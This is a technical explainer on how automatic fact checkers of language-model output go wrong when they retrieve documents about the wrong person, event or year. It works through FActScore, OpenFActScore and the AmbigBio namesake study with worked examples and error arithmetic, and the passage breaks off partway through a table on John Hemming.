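# How wrong source documents distort fact checking of generated text about several entities

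## How generated text is checked against source documents

Automatic fact checking of generated text uses software to decide which statements in a language model's output agree with a trusted collection of documents. Researchers use the results to rank models by accuracy, and developers use them to find mistakes before readers do. One verdict on a whole text would be too coarse for either purpose, because a fluent paragraph usually mixes true and false statements. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) studied biographies written by three commercial systems and counted an average of between 26 and 41 separate pieces of information per biography.

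Checkers therefore break the text into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information (often called atomic claims or atomic facts in the literature). They search for documents that bear on each claim, and a model called the verifier then reads the claim beside the retrieved text and gives a verdict. *ElementCheck* (2026) presents this sequence of decomposing, retrieving and verifying as the typical design for long texts. Iqbal, Wang and colleagues (2024) built the steps in *OpenFactCheck* as interchangeable parts, so a user can combine the claim processor of one published system with the retriever of another and the verifier of a third.

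The weak point is the middle step, retrieval. A verifier that receives a page about the wrong person can read it correctly and still return the wrong verdict, and the error is not visible in the final score. There are more opportunities for this mistake when a text names several people or reports last week's news than when it is about one famous person. Iqbal and colleagues concede that their module for testing checkers evaluates only the verification step, so developers cannot use it to trace an error to an earlier step.

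### One paragraph through the pipeline

Suppose a language model writes the following about an engineering prize. The people, the prize and all the documents below are invented for this example.

> Ines Varga, a hydrologist from Szeged, won the Corwen Prize in Cardiff on 12 November 2026. She shared it with Daniel Moss, a bridge engineer who designed the Tarn footbridge. Moss had already won the prize in 2019.

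The claim extractor turns these three sentences into eight claims. It also has to decontextualise them, which means rewriting each claim so that it keeps its meaning without the surrounding text. For example, it must rewrite "She shared it with Daniel Moss" as "Ines Varga shared the 2026 Corwen Prize with Daniel Moss", because the original wording gives almost no information to use in the search that follows. Suppose the extractor does this correctly for seven of the claims but drops the year from the eighth, producing "The Corwen Prize ceremony took place in Cardiff".

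The checker then searches the knowledge source, the whole collection available to it, using each claim as a query, often word for word. In this example, the knowledge source is an online encyclopedia and a news archive. The checker picks one of the ranked results as the source document, the page or article whose text will decide the claim. This is easy for Varga because nobody else in the collection has her name. But the collection covers three men called Daniel Moss: the engineer, a footballer with far more coverage, and a chemist who won the Corwen Prize in 2019. It also contains very similar reports on each year's ceremony.

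The next step is passage retrieval, which selects the parts of the available documents that the verifier will read. Some systems combine this step with the choice of document. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) stores each Wikipedia paragraph separately and keeps the 24 that best match a claim. Because every paragraph comes from a page about a particular person, such a system still chooses documents, but the choice is harder to see.

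The verifier then returns a verdict on each claim. Some checkers allow two verdicts, supported and not supported. Others allow three: supported, refuted, and not enough information, for evidence that neither supports nor refutes the claim. A text's factual precision is the share of its claims judged "supported", and FActScore averages this share over many texts.

The table below shows how a check of the Varga paragraph might go wrong. The second column shows whether the right source (the document in the collection that settles the claim) supports the claim.

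| Claim | Right source supports it? | What the verifier reads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines Varga is a hydrologist | Yes | Varga's page | Supported |
| Ines Varga comes from Szeged | No; true, but in no document | Varga's page, which has no birthplace | Not supported |
| Ines Varga won the Corwen Prize on 12 November 2026 | Yes | Report on the 2024 ceremony, with other winners | Not supported |
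| The Corwen Prize ceremony took place in Cardiff | No; the 2026 ceremony was in Swansea | Report on the 2024 ceremony, in Cardiff | Supported |
| Ines Varga shared the 2026 prize with Daniel Moss | Yes | 2026 report, passage on the speeches | Not supported |
| Daniel Moss is a bridge engineer | Yes | The footballer's page | Not supported |
| Daniel Moss designed the Tarn footbridge | Yes | The engineer's page: "Moss drew the plans for the Tarn footbridge" | Not supported |
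| Daniel Moss won the Corwen Prize in 2019 | No; he only reached the shortlist | The chemist's page | Supported |

The checker reports a factual precision of three in eight, or 37.5%, but the right documents support five in eight claims, or 62.5%. The 25-point gap understates how often the checker is wrong, because six of the eight verdicts are wrong and some of the errors cancel out in the total.

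### Four faults behind one score

Four verdicts in the table rest on the wrong document: one on the footballer's page, one on the chemist's page, and two on the 2024 report. These are source-selection errors, a term that covers both choosing a document about the wrong entity, event or time and missing the document that settles the claim. For the shared prize, the checker had the right report but took the wrong passage from it. For the footbridge, it had the right passage, but the verifier failed to connect "drew the plans" with "designed". Varga does come from Szeged, but no document in the collection mentions it, so "not supported" is the correct verdict relative to this knowledge source, even though it counts a true claim against the model that wrote the paragraph.

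Each lost claim counts as zero in the average, whatever the cause, but different causes need different fixes. A better verifier does not help when the source is the footballer's page, and a birthplace that nobody wrote down cannot be found with a better search engine.

How often each fault occurs depends on how freely the checker can search. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from a checker that drew passages only from the page of the person in question, so it almost certainly had the right document. In 21 cases, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In five, the verifier judged correctly when given only the right passage but wrongly when other passages were included. Two claims depended on context that the extractor had removed, one case was an annotation error, and in one the verifier had the right passage but misjudged the claim. Some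 of the 21 claims could not be checked from any selection of passages, because establishing that an actor did not appear in a film, for example, requires reading the whole page.

*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer review, found a different balance of causes in 150 inspected errors. In 54 of them (36%), the supporting passage never reached the verifier. In another 83 (55.3%), the verifier received the passage but did not accept it as support because some fine detail, such as an exact count, did not appear word for word. Wrong documents become more prominent as a cause when the search covers all of Wikipedia. In 250 errors that Dixit and Pandey labelled by hand, retrieval failures were the largest group, and the main kind of retrieval failure was finding pages about a different entity with the same or a similar name. Because they balanced their sample across confidence levels,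 labels and datasets, it is better evidence for how the causes rank than for how often each occurs in ordinary use.

Gaps in the knowledge source are harder to count, because someone has to search outside it. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that Wikipedia did not support, all about little-known people, and searched for them on the web. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which they found on Google Books. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) suggests a larger problem, reporting that Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the biography claims that a web search supported.

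### Why wrong documents mostly reject, and sometimes support

A false rejection is a verdict of "not supported" for a claim that the right source supports, and a false support is a verdict of "supported" for a claim that the right source does not support. Wrong documents cause both errors, usually in very unequal numbers.

A specific claim about one entity is rarely true of another. If a true claim that a man builds bridges is checked against the page of a footballer with the same name, the page may not mention bridges at all, or it can seem to contradict the claim. Careful designs distinguish missing evidence from contradiction. *FEVER* (2018), a large benchmark of claims about Wikipedia content, does not treat a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer as refuting "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can have two citizenships. Without more explicit evidence, the label should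 be "not enough information". *LLMpedia* (2026) forbids its verifier from labelling a claim "refuted" when the evidence does not mention it, and warns that without this rule the measured rate of false claims would be too high. The verifier prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also covers wrong documents explicitly. Under its rules, a passage about a namesake can neither support nor refute a claim, and a measurement for one year does not by itself refute a claim about another.

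These rules are useful, but they do not raise factual precision, because they change the verdict on the claim about Moss the engineer from "refuted" to "not enough information", and neither verdict counts as support.

A claim gets false support when it fits the wrong document but not the right one. This is rare when the two documents describe unrelated people, but much more common when they describe similar things, which search engines often confuse. For example, two athletes with the same name may have played for the same club, and an annual ceremony may take place in one city for ten years and then move. In the Varga example, the verifier reads the chemist's page correctly but accepts the chemist's prize as evidence of one the engineer never won.

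When entities share a name, retrievers are more likely to miss the right page if the claim is about a less famous one. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, built sets of queries about entities with the same name, such as Abe Lincoln the president and Abe Lincoln the trombonist. For a question about which instrument Abe Lincoln plays, one retriever ranked the president's page first and the musician's sixth. On fact-checking claims about people, a simple word-matching retriever ranked the right page first for 28.5% of claims about the best-known person with a name and 8.2% of claims about the others. The best of the four retrievers on this task reached 64.4% and 49.0%. These systems are old and the absolute figures are probably out of date, but R2VC's error sample from 2026 still includes pages about the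 wrong entity.

The evidence supports fairly well the view that wrong documents mostly lead a checker to reject claims, with two qualifications. Most of the 250 errors that Dixit and Pandey labelled were claims with a definite correct answer that ended as "uncertain", and swaps between support and refutation were less common. However, their system returns "uncertain" whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, which inflates that group, and the errors that came from failed retrieval were the most confident. The second qualification is that a verifier seems to give a definite verdict when it has a page on the right subject, even if the page does not settle the claim. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran one checker first on tiny stores of hand-picked evidence and then on all of Wikipedia. With the full store, it made 51 errors on claims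 whose correct label was "not enough information", and 48 of them were definite verdicts of "supported" or "refuted".

A verifier can also misread an accurate source and accept a false claim. In one example from Min and colleagues, a verifier given retrieved passages accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect.

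Some checkers now guard specifically against false support. *CoVer* (2026) adds a second check that runs only after a verdict of "supported" and discards the support if it concerns a different entity, time or scope. This second check does not review true claims that the checker rejected because it used the wrong page.

### What source errors do to the average

A little arithmetic shows how these errors reach the score. The numbers here are illustrations and come from no experiment. Let p be the share of claims that the right source supports, and r the chance that the checker selects the right document. On a wrong document, let u be the chance that it accepts a supported claim and v the chance that it accepts an unsupported one. So u measures correct verdicts reached by luck, and v measures false support. If the verifier reads perfectly, then

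measured precision = rp + (1 − r)[pu + (1 − p)v].

The term rp is the supported claims that met the right document. The rest is whatever gets accepted on wrong documents, deservedly or not.

Suppose a text makes 1,000 claims, and the right documents support 800 of them (p = 0.8). The checker finds the right document for 70% of claims (r = 0.7), so it accepts 560 of the 800. It checks the other 240 against wrong documents and accepts 10% of them (u = 0.1), or 24. It also checks 60 of the 200 unsupported claims against wrong documents and accepts 5% of those (v = 0.05), or 3. In total it accepts 587 claims, so the text scores 58.7% instead of 80%, even though the checker never misreads a document.

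In another example, p = 0.5 and r is still 0.7, but the wrong documents concern close look-alikes, so u = 0.4 and v = 0.6. An unsupported claim is then more likely than a supported one to pass on a wrong document, which could happen if the writing model had mixed up two namesakes. The checker accepts 350 claims on the right document, plus 60 supported and 90 unsupported claims on wrong documents, for a total of 500 out of 1,000. The score is 50%, which equals the true share of supported claims.

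| Per 1,000 claims | p = 0.8, u = 0.1, v = 0.05 | p = 0.5, u = 0.4, v = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the right source supports | 800 | 500 |
| Claims the checker accepts | 587 | 500 |
| False rejections | 216 | 90 |
| False supports | 3 | 90 |
| Wrong verdicts in all | 219 | 180 |

An average score can be accurate even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. In the second case, 18% of the verdicts are wrong, not far below the 21.9% in the first case, where the score is off by more than 21 points.

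Subtracting p from the formula gives the error in the score, (1 − r)[(1 − p)v − p(1 − u)]. The chance of finding the right document, r, affects only the size of the error, while u, v and the quality of the text, p, determine its direction. False rejections and false supports balance when p = v/(1 − u + v), which is about 5% in the first example and exactly 50% in the second. The checker scores a text too low if p is above that point and too high if it is below. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that any imperfect automatic judge follows the same pattern, scoring weak systems too high and strong ones too low. Its general formula, also given in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), reduces to the one here when wrong documents are the only source of error.

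Guards such as *CoVer*'s can make individual verdicts more accurate but the average less accurate, because they remove false support without reducing false rejection. A perfect guard would refuse all support from wrong documents, which sets both u and v to zero and leaves a measured precision of rp. In the second example, wrong verdicts would fall from 180 to 150 per 1,000, but the score would drop from a correct 50% to 35%.

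Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that goes back to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. It estimates both error rates on a sample with human labels and solves for the true share. With known error rates, it corrects the 58.7% in the first example back to 80%. The labels have to come from people who looked at the right documents, because annotators who see only the pages the checker retrieved will confirm its mistakes. The correction fixes only the average, not the individual wrong verdicts.

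The formula oversimplifies by giving every claim the same r. A real checker will find the famous footballer more easily than the engineer, and it has two chances to fail on a claim that needs two documents. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of retrieval in real systems by replacing retrieved evidence with evidence chosen by human annotators. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points for two language models on four sets of human-written claims. On one set, of social-media posts about climate, the same models did 19 and 24 points better when they saw only the claim than when they also saw the retrieved evidence. Part of that gap is an artefact, because many of the labels can be guessed from the wording of the claims.

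In practice, too, a checker can estimate average precision accurately even when its individual verdicts are poor. When Min and colleagues tested checkers on biographies written by ChatGPT, the checker built on ChatGPT was better at picking out unsupported claims, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 80.2 against 70.5 for one built on a small LLaMA model. Yet its estimate of factual precision was off by 6.8 points, while the LLaMA checker's was off by only 0.4. The ChatGPT checker erred mostly towards "supported", while the LLaMA checker's errors ran in both directions and cancelled out. An accurate average may be enough for ranking models, but a developer who deletes every sentence marked as unsupported relies on each verdict separately, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out.

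## FActScore: biographies checked against one known page

The arithmetic above depends on r, the chance that a checker selects the right document for a claim. FActScore, a 2023 method that many later checkers build on, keeps r close to one by design. Min and colleagues asked language models for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, and their automatic checker looked for evidence only on the page of the person they had asked about. The models it used are long out of date, but researchers still use its definition of factual precision, and many still check a text against its subject's own page. FActScore is a useful baseline for how a checker performs when it hardly has to choose documents.

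### What the score counts

Take a language model M, a set of requests and a knowledge source C. For each request, M either declines or returns a text y. The score of a text is its factual precision,

f(y) = (number of claims in y that C supports) / (number of claims in y),

and the FActScore of M is the average of f(y) over the requests it answers. A text with 15 claims has the same weight in this average as a text with 60. Requests that M declines drop out, so a model can raise its score by refusing to write about obscure people. For this reason, Min and colleagues advise publishing the share of refusals and the number of claims beside the score. The software that Min (2023) released also applies a length penalty by default, which the definition does not include. If a text has n claims and n is below ten, the software multiplies its score by exp(1 − 10/n), so a text with five claims keeps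 about 37% of its score.

The definition rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether C supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in C do not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because together they come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Two annotators labelled the same claims in a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which system wrote the text. Most disagreements were over claims that were open to debate. For example, Wikipedia titles one article "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", although Fischer commercialised the metal detector and did not invent it. Even a single page can break the third assumption. The article on Tim Fischer, an Australian ambassador to the Holy See, gives the start of his term as 2009 in the text and 2008 in a table.

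### The 183 people and the annotators' wider search

The human-labelled data cover 183 people. Min and colleagues drew them from Wikidata, a database of structured facts linked to Wikipedia, and kept only people with a Wikipedia page. They sampled evenly across five levels of fame and four world regions, so many of the people are obscure. They then prompted InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine, with "Tell me a bio of" and each person's name.

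InstructGPT split each biography into claims, and annotators corrected the split. A second group of annotators, hired for their experience in fact checking, labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The irrelevant label covers claims that elaborate on an earlier false claim or describe the wrong subject. When asked about John Estes, PerplexityAI described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. The annotators knew whom the request named, so they could see the mistake, and they marked all four claims irrelevant whether or not they were true of William. The published percentages show that irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so they lower the score just as unsupported ones do.

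InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

The annotators could use much more evidence than the automatic checker later could. Their screen opened on one Wikipedia page, but the instructions described it as "only an estimate of the most relevant page" and told them to search the rest of Wikipedia. They could not use other websites or their own knowledge. They judged each claim in the context of its original sentence. To reject the claim that the notable films of the actress Julia Faye include *Cleopatra* (1934), they looked for the film on her page and for her on the film's page, and found neither. The labels therefore record what Wikipedia as a whole supports, as the definition requires.

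### How the estimator gets its page

Labelling by hand cost about four dollars per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic estimator. InstructGPT splits the text into claims. For each claim, the estimator takes passages of up to 256 tokens (roughly 190 words) from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 April 2023, ranks them by how well they match the person's name plus the claim, and keeps the best five. It then gives the verifier these passages, the claim and the question "True or False?".

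Some versions add a second test, in which the words of the claim are hidden one at a time and another model estimates the probability of each hidden word from the retrieved text. These versions accept a claim only if the verifier answers "True" and the average probability is above 0.3.

The most important restriction, which appendix B.1 mentions in half a sentence, is that all the passages come from the topic person's own page. In Min's code, the user supplies a topic with each text, and the program fetches the page with exactly that title, or stops with an error if there isn't exactly one such page. The list of people to ask about is also a list of Wikipedia titles. Entity linking, which means matching a name to one particular person, was complete before any check began because the people were sampled from database entries that already pointed to pages.

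Knowing the topic also makes up for badly worded claims. The worked examples given to InstructGPT include claims such as "He has worked with Tim McGraw", which would be a useless query for a search across all of Wikipedia because it doesn't name the person. FActScore's code adds the person's name to the query and also gives it to the verifier, so its absence from the claim does little harm.

But even a biography of one person contains claims about others. In the same worked example, a sentence about a music producer yields ten claims, and three are about someone else, such as "Taylor Swift is an artist". The estimator would check that claim against the producer's page.

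### Why the choice of retriever made no difference

Min and colleagues compared BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query, with two sizes of GTR, a neural retriever that compares meanings. The choice of retriever changed the verifier's F1 score by at most 0.7 points, and they concluded that the estimator is not sensitive to the retrieval system.

That conclusion applies only to ranking passages within one page. Min's code looks up the page first, and BM25 and GTR then rank the same list of passages, so neither could return a page about a namesake, however poor its ranking. Five full passages come to about 950 words. If an article is shorter than that, both retrievers return all of it and can differ only in the order. This probably happened often, because the sample includes many obscure people.

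Retrievers differ much more when they must choose between documents. In the namesake test by Chen and colleagues described earlier, the word-matching retriever ranked the right page first far less often than the best system. BM25's good result in FActScore therefore doesn't show that it would be reliable in an open search.

### Error rate and F1

Min and colleagues evaluated the estimator by error rate and F1. The error rate is the difference, in percentage points, between the score from human labels and the estimated score. F1 measures how well the checker identifies individual unsupported claims. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected claims that were unsupported) and recall (the share of unsupported claims that the checker rejected).

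The two measures treat mistakes differently. Let t be the number of unsupported claims the checker correctly rejects, a the number of false rejections and b the number of false supports. Then

F1 = 2t / (2t + a + b),

while the error rate is |b − a| / n for n claims, if every text is equally long. F1 depends on the sum of the two kinds of mistake, and the error rate depends on their difference.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 claims are unsupported. One checker wrongly accepts eight of the 40 and makes no other mistakes. Its F1 is 64/72, or 89%, and its error rate is 8 points. Another wrongly accepts 12 claims and wrongly rejects 12. Its F1 is 56/80, or 70%, but its error rate is zero because the mistakes cancel out.

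The table gives the published results for several versions of the estimator. Each cell lists the error rate first and F1 second. ChatGPT appears both as a writer of biographies and as a verifier.

| Version of the checker | InstructGPT's texts | ChatGPT's texts | PerplexityAI's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA with passages | 14.1 / 78.7 | 17.1 / 61.9 | 0.1 / 51.1 |
| LLaMA with passages and hidden-word test | 1.4 / 83.2 | 0.4 / 70.5 | 9.9 / 53.3 |
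| ChatGPT with passages | 5.1 / 87.5 | 6.8 / 80.2 | 0.8 / 65.8 |
| ChatGPT with passages and hidden-word test | 5.2 / 86.6 | 4.7 / 77.8 | 8.7 / 60.8 |
| ChatGPT without passages | 39.6 / 40.0 | 31.7 / 25.4 | 3.3 / 25.4 |
| Rejecting every claim | 42.5 / 71.4 | 58.3 / 58.3 | 71.5 / 30.9 |

The paper's headline error rate of below 2% comes from choosing the best version of the checker for each model tested. No single version stays below 2% for all three models. The combined LLaMA checker is very accurate on InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's texts but is off by 9.9 points on PerplexityAI's. Someone scoring a new model can't know in advance which version will suit it, and Min and colleagues recommend running two versions and reporting how well they correlate.

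PerplexityAI's column shows that a checker can have a small error rate and still judge individual claims poorly. Without any passages, ChatGPT estimated the average to within 3.3 points, but its F1 of 25.4 was lower than the 30.9 that a checker would get by rejecting every claim. F1 also depends on how many unsupported claims there are to find, so it is fair for comparing checkers on the same texts but misleading across columns.

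When ChatGPT checked biographies that ChatGPT had written, giving it five passages from the right page raised its F1 from 25.4 to 80.2. A checker with an open search has to find that page first to get this gain.

### The errors that remained

Min and colleagues audited 30 wrong verdicts, all from the ChatGPT verifier that was given passages. None of the causes they listed was a page about the wrong person, because the page lookup had ruled that out.

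In the largest group, the 70% of cases where the passages held no direct evidence, the evidence may have been on the right page but outside the five passages, on a different page, or nowhere in Wikipedia. The audit does not separate these situations, and more passages would help only in the first. Short pages seem to contribute to the problem. *Multi-FAct* (2024), which applied the method in several languages, found that the estimate was closer to the human score when the reference article was longer. *FaStfact* (2025) addresses missing evidence by fetching entire web pages from search results.

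This verifier probably also accepted many claims for which it had no direct evidence, since most of its errors were false supports. The prompt makes this more likely because it offers no "not enough information" option. If the answer contains neither "true" nor "false", Min's code counts the claim as supported unless the answer includes "not", "cannot", "unknown" or "information". The verifier that Pavlíček and colleagues tested also tended to give a definite verdict when the page did not settle the claim.

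### Evidence on someone else's page

Two examples from the paper show what a one-page rule misses. PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*, a Romanian newspaper. Arbore's page does not mention this, but the newspaper's page does. The evidence for another claim, that the cricketer Jack Leach is a left-handed batsman, was in a squad table on the page about the England team.

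Both examples come from the analysis of the human labels. An annotator marked the Arbore claim "not supported", and two annotators disagreed about Leach because one had missed the table. Annotators could search all of Wikipedia and still overlooked evidence on a second page. The estimator could not have found that evidence even with a better retriever, because it never opens the newspaper's page or the team's. Even a better verifier, if it goes strictly by its passages, has to reject both claims, which is wrong under the definition because Wikipedia supports them.

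With a perfect verifier, checking claims against only the person's page can only lower the score. Any claim supported by that page is also supported by Wikipedia, so no claim is wrongly marked as supported, but every claim that needs another page is marked as unsupported. The formula from the previous section reduces to rp, where p is the share of claims supported somewhere in Wikipedia and r is now the share of those that the person's own page supports. If p is 80% and r is 90%, the score is 72%.

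This loss is hard to see in the published results, partly because the ChatGPT verifier's false supports push the score the other way. Human labels can also hide it. If an annotator misses the newspaper's page and marks a claim "not supported", an estimator that rejects the claim for the same reason is counted as correct. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked "not supported" and found three annotation errors. They attributed such errors mainly to information missing from the subject's own page. Annotators also sometimes confused people, and one disagreement came from mixing up Carlos Alfonso with Carlos J. Alfonso.

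*FactOWL* (Sakhovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider search on the same biographies, using a newer verifier and a live Wikipedia search. With five pages instead of one, the checker's score for PerplexityAI rose from 62.2% to 67.9%, closer to the human figure of 71.5%. The scores for the other two systems rose by about two points. The wider search also doubled the number of passages from five to ten, so the extra pages may not explain all of the increase.

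On the original FActScore claims, where differences in claim extraction cannot affect the comparison, the wider search made the checker less accurate for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. The one-page version had been within about a point of the human figures, but the five-page version accepted too many claims, by 2.4 and 3.0 points respectively. For PerplexityAI, the wider search still helped, cutting the shortfall from 10.4 points to 6.9. PerplexityAI often copied its search results, so its texts may rely more on information from other pages, though Sakhovskiy and colleagues did not test this.

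Namesakes become a problem again once the checker has to search. The FActScore data includes a William Post, whom a model had described as a lottery winner. A Wikipedia search for the name returns C. W. Post, a breakfast cereal maker who died in 1914, then a businessman called William Post, and then the lottery winner. A checker that kept only the first result would check the biography against the wrong person's page. The one-page version of FactOWL scored two to three points lower with live search than with a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Wrong pages could explain some of that drop, but so could edits to the articles since 2023.

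### Where the assumptions weaken

Min and colleagues suggest that the method could also check texts about recent events, with a collection of news articles as the knowledge source. All three assumptions are weaker for news. Articles can conflict, since early reports of an accident may give two deaths and later ones five, and they overlap because several outlets often repeat the same agency story. People can then dispute whether the collection supports "two people died" unless the checker fixes a reference time, the date as of which it judges the claim. FActScore avoided most of these problems by using a copy of Wikipedia from around the time the annotators finished. The released software still uses that copy by default, and it is too old to support the true claim that the businessman William Post died in February 2024.

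Weighting every claim equally is harder to defend when a text names several people. If a text confuses two men called Daniel Moss, that mistake can make every later claim about him wrong, yet the claim that identifies him counts no more than any other claim in the score. A biography that blends several people of the same name is even harder to score, because each claim may be true of one of them.

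The page lookup also assumes that each text has one topic and that someone already knows which document covers it, though the paper does not list this assumption. The invented paragraph about the Corwen Prize has no such document. If the checker treats Ines Varga as the topic, it will use her page to judge three claims that are only about Moss. If it treats the ceremony as the topic, it has to choose between reports from different years, which a title lookup cannot do.

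Min and colleagues also tried the method outside biographies, in an experiment described in appendix B.5. They asked ChatGPT to summarise ten research papers on language processing and checked the summaries against the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in that field. The estimator gave a score of 73.61%, compared with 66.20% from the researchers' own labels, an error of 7.41 points. They saw this as a sign that the method can generalise, but stressed that the test was small. The experiment did not test document choice, because Min's code uses each paper's title as the topic, so the estimator could look up the right paper directly.

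### What OpenFActScore changed

Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the method with models that anyone can download, because the original needs paid commercial models and the first LLaMA weights had become hard to obtain. They tested four models for each step. To extract claims, they chose Olmo, which has public training data and produced claims almost as similar to the human-corrected ones as those from Gemma, the best model. To verify claims, they chose Gemma, which had the smallest total error on the original human-labelled claims.

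Gemma scored InstructGPT at 48.8%, ChatGPT at 60.0% and PerplexityAI at 67.3%. Compared with the human labels, its score was 6.3 points too high for InstructGPT, the weakest system, and 4.2 points too low for PerplexityAI, the strongest. Lee and colleagues describe this pattern for imperfect judges. The pattern was much stronger with Qwen as verifier: its scores span fewer than ten points, while the human scores span 29.

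Lage and Ostermann then ran the full system on biographies by ten models from the original study. The resulting scores correlate at above 0.99 with those from both settings recommended for the original software. The models rank in the same order as in the original ChatGPT setting, while the LLaMA setting swaps the top two, GPT-4 and ChatGPT. But the scores are much lower. GPT-4 gets 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% in the original settings. A high correlation is good evidence that two checkers rank models alike, but it doesn't show that either checker's scores are at the right level.

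Claim extraction may explain some of the drop, though Lage and Ostermann did not test this. When Gemma judged human-corrected claims, its score for ChatGPT was only 1.7 points too high. The new system, using claims extracted by Olmo and a different set of people, scored ChatGPT at 46.5%, which is 25 points lower than the original ChatGPT setting scored it on the same texts.

They changed the extractor and the verifier but kept the retrieval step, in which GTR selects the five best passages. They built on the original code, so they presumably kept its page lookup too. They did not report F1 for individual verdicts or test the choice of document. The near-perfect correlation is therefore between checkers that probably all used the same page.

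One-page checking is still common. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checks text against the subject's own Wikipedia article and, separately, against the web. *It's All Training* (2026) gives the verifier the article itself and adds an "inconclusive" verdict. These two changes address two of the weaknesses in the original design. Its 500 topics come from a list of Wikipedia articles, so the source document for each text is again chosen in advance.

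## AmbigBio: one name shared by several people

Checking a text against one known page works only if the checker already knows which person the text is about, and a name alone may not identify that person. Wikipedia has pages on two American sportsmen called Dick Hanley. One, a swimmer born in 1936, won a silver medal at the 1956 Olympics. The other, an American football player and coach, lived from 1894 to 1970. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked Llama-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, for a biography of Dick Hanley. The biography gave the swimmer's birth year, 1936, and the football coach's death year, 1970.

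Neither man has both the birth date and the death date given in the biography. The model used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, when the swimmer was still alive. Yet every claim in the biography passes, giving it a factual precision of 100%, because the swimmer's page supports the birth and the coach's page supports the death. FActScore's page lookup cannot determine which man the biography describes, because the page titled "Dick Hanley" only lists people with that name.

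### Merged people and mismatched evidence

Two mistakes together produce that 100%. The writing model merged two people into one, and the checker then accepted evidence about either man for claims that a reader would take to be about a single man. The checker's mistake is mismatched evidence, meaning the source document is about a different person from the claim. Either mistake can happen without the other.

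| | Checker keeps to the right person's page | Checker accepts any namesake's page |
|---|---|---|
| Text describes one person | Verdicts are right if the verifier reads well | A false claim passes if it is true of a namesake |
| Text merges two people | Claims taken from the second person fail | Every claim that is true of either person passes |

Mismatched evidence can also make a checker reject true claims, as it did for Daniel Moss the engineer. Chen and colleagues measured how much namesakes reduce a checker's accuracy when the text itself doesn't mix up different people. Their test claims are single sentences about one person, such as "Abe Lincoln played the trombone", and half of them are true, so guessing would get about 50% right. A classifier labelled 77.7% of the claims about people correctly when given the right page, but only 59.8% when given the 20 pages that a retriever ranked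 highest. For the less famous people with a given name, accuracy fell from 80.3% with the right page to 57.7% with the retrieved pages. The classifier dates from 2021, and a modern verifier would surely interpret the pages better, but its accuracy would still depend on which pages it received.

### How Chiang and Lee collected merged biographies

Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio to find out how often models merge people with the same name. It contains 500 names drawn at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a title. Each name belongs to 4.6 people on average.

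For each name, they searched Wikipedia with the query "Tell me a bio of" and the name, and kept the five best 100-word passages. These passages covered an average of 2.2 people with the name. They then asked a language model to write a biography of "the person" using only those passages, and warned it that some might be irrelevant. They left in the page titles, which often contain a label such as "(swimmer)", so the model usually had enough information to tell the people apart. It could write about only one person or describe several separately.

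For each text, Chiang and Lee compare the number of people that a reader with no outside knowledge would see in it with the number of real people whose details it contains. For example, a text on Joseph F. Smith first describes a president of the Mormon church born in 1838, and then a Pennsylvania politician born in 1920, so both counts are two. In the Hanley text, a reader would see one man, but the details come from two.

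### D-FActScore, step by step

D-FActScore (short for Disambig-FActScore) is a version of factual precision that penalises merging. It works in four steps.

1. Split the text into claims, as FActScore does.
2. Put two claims in the same group if an uninformed reader may take them to be about the same individual.
3. Link each group to one entity in the knowledge source.
4. Verify every claim in a group against that entity's page and no other.

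Suppose a text y has n claims in N groups, A₁ to A_N, and Cᵢ is the page of the entity linked to group Aᵢ. Then

D-FActScore(y) = (1/n) × Σᵢ (number of claims in Aᵢ that Cᵢ supports).

The automatic version links each group to the entity whose page supports the largest share of the group's claims. Trying every page in Wikipedia would take too long, so it considers only the entities in the five passages that the writing model received.

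FActScore counts the claims that at least one page supports. When the whole text forms one group, D-FActScore counts only the claims that the best single page supports, so with the same verdicts it can never be higher than FActScore.

The penalty is also fairly mild. If the pages of two people together support every claim, the better of the two pages must support at least half of them. A biography that blends two people in equal parts therefore scores at least 50%, even though it describes no real person.

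### John Hemming: from 100% to 71%

One generated biography in the study introduces John Hemming, a British historian and explorer born in 1935. Partway through, it starts describing other people with the same or a similar name, without any noticeable sign of the change. The table splits the text into seven claims for illustration. GPT-3.5, which did the splitting in the study, would probably have split it into smaller claims.

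| Claim about John Hemming | Whose details these are | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born on 5 January 1935 | The historian | Supported | Supported |
| A historian and explorer | The historian | Supported | Supported |
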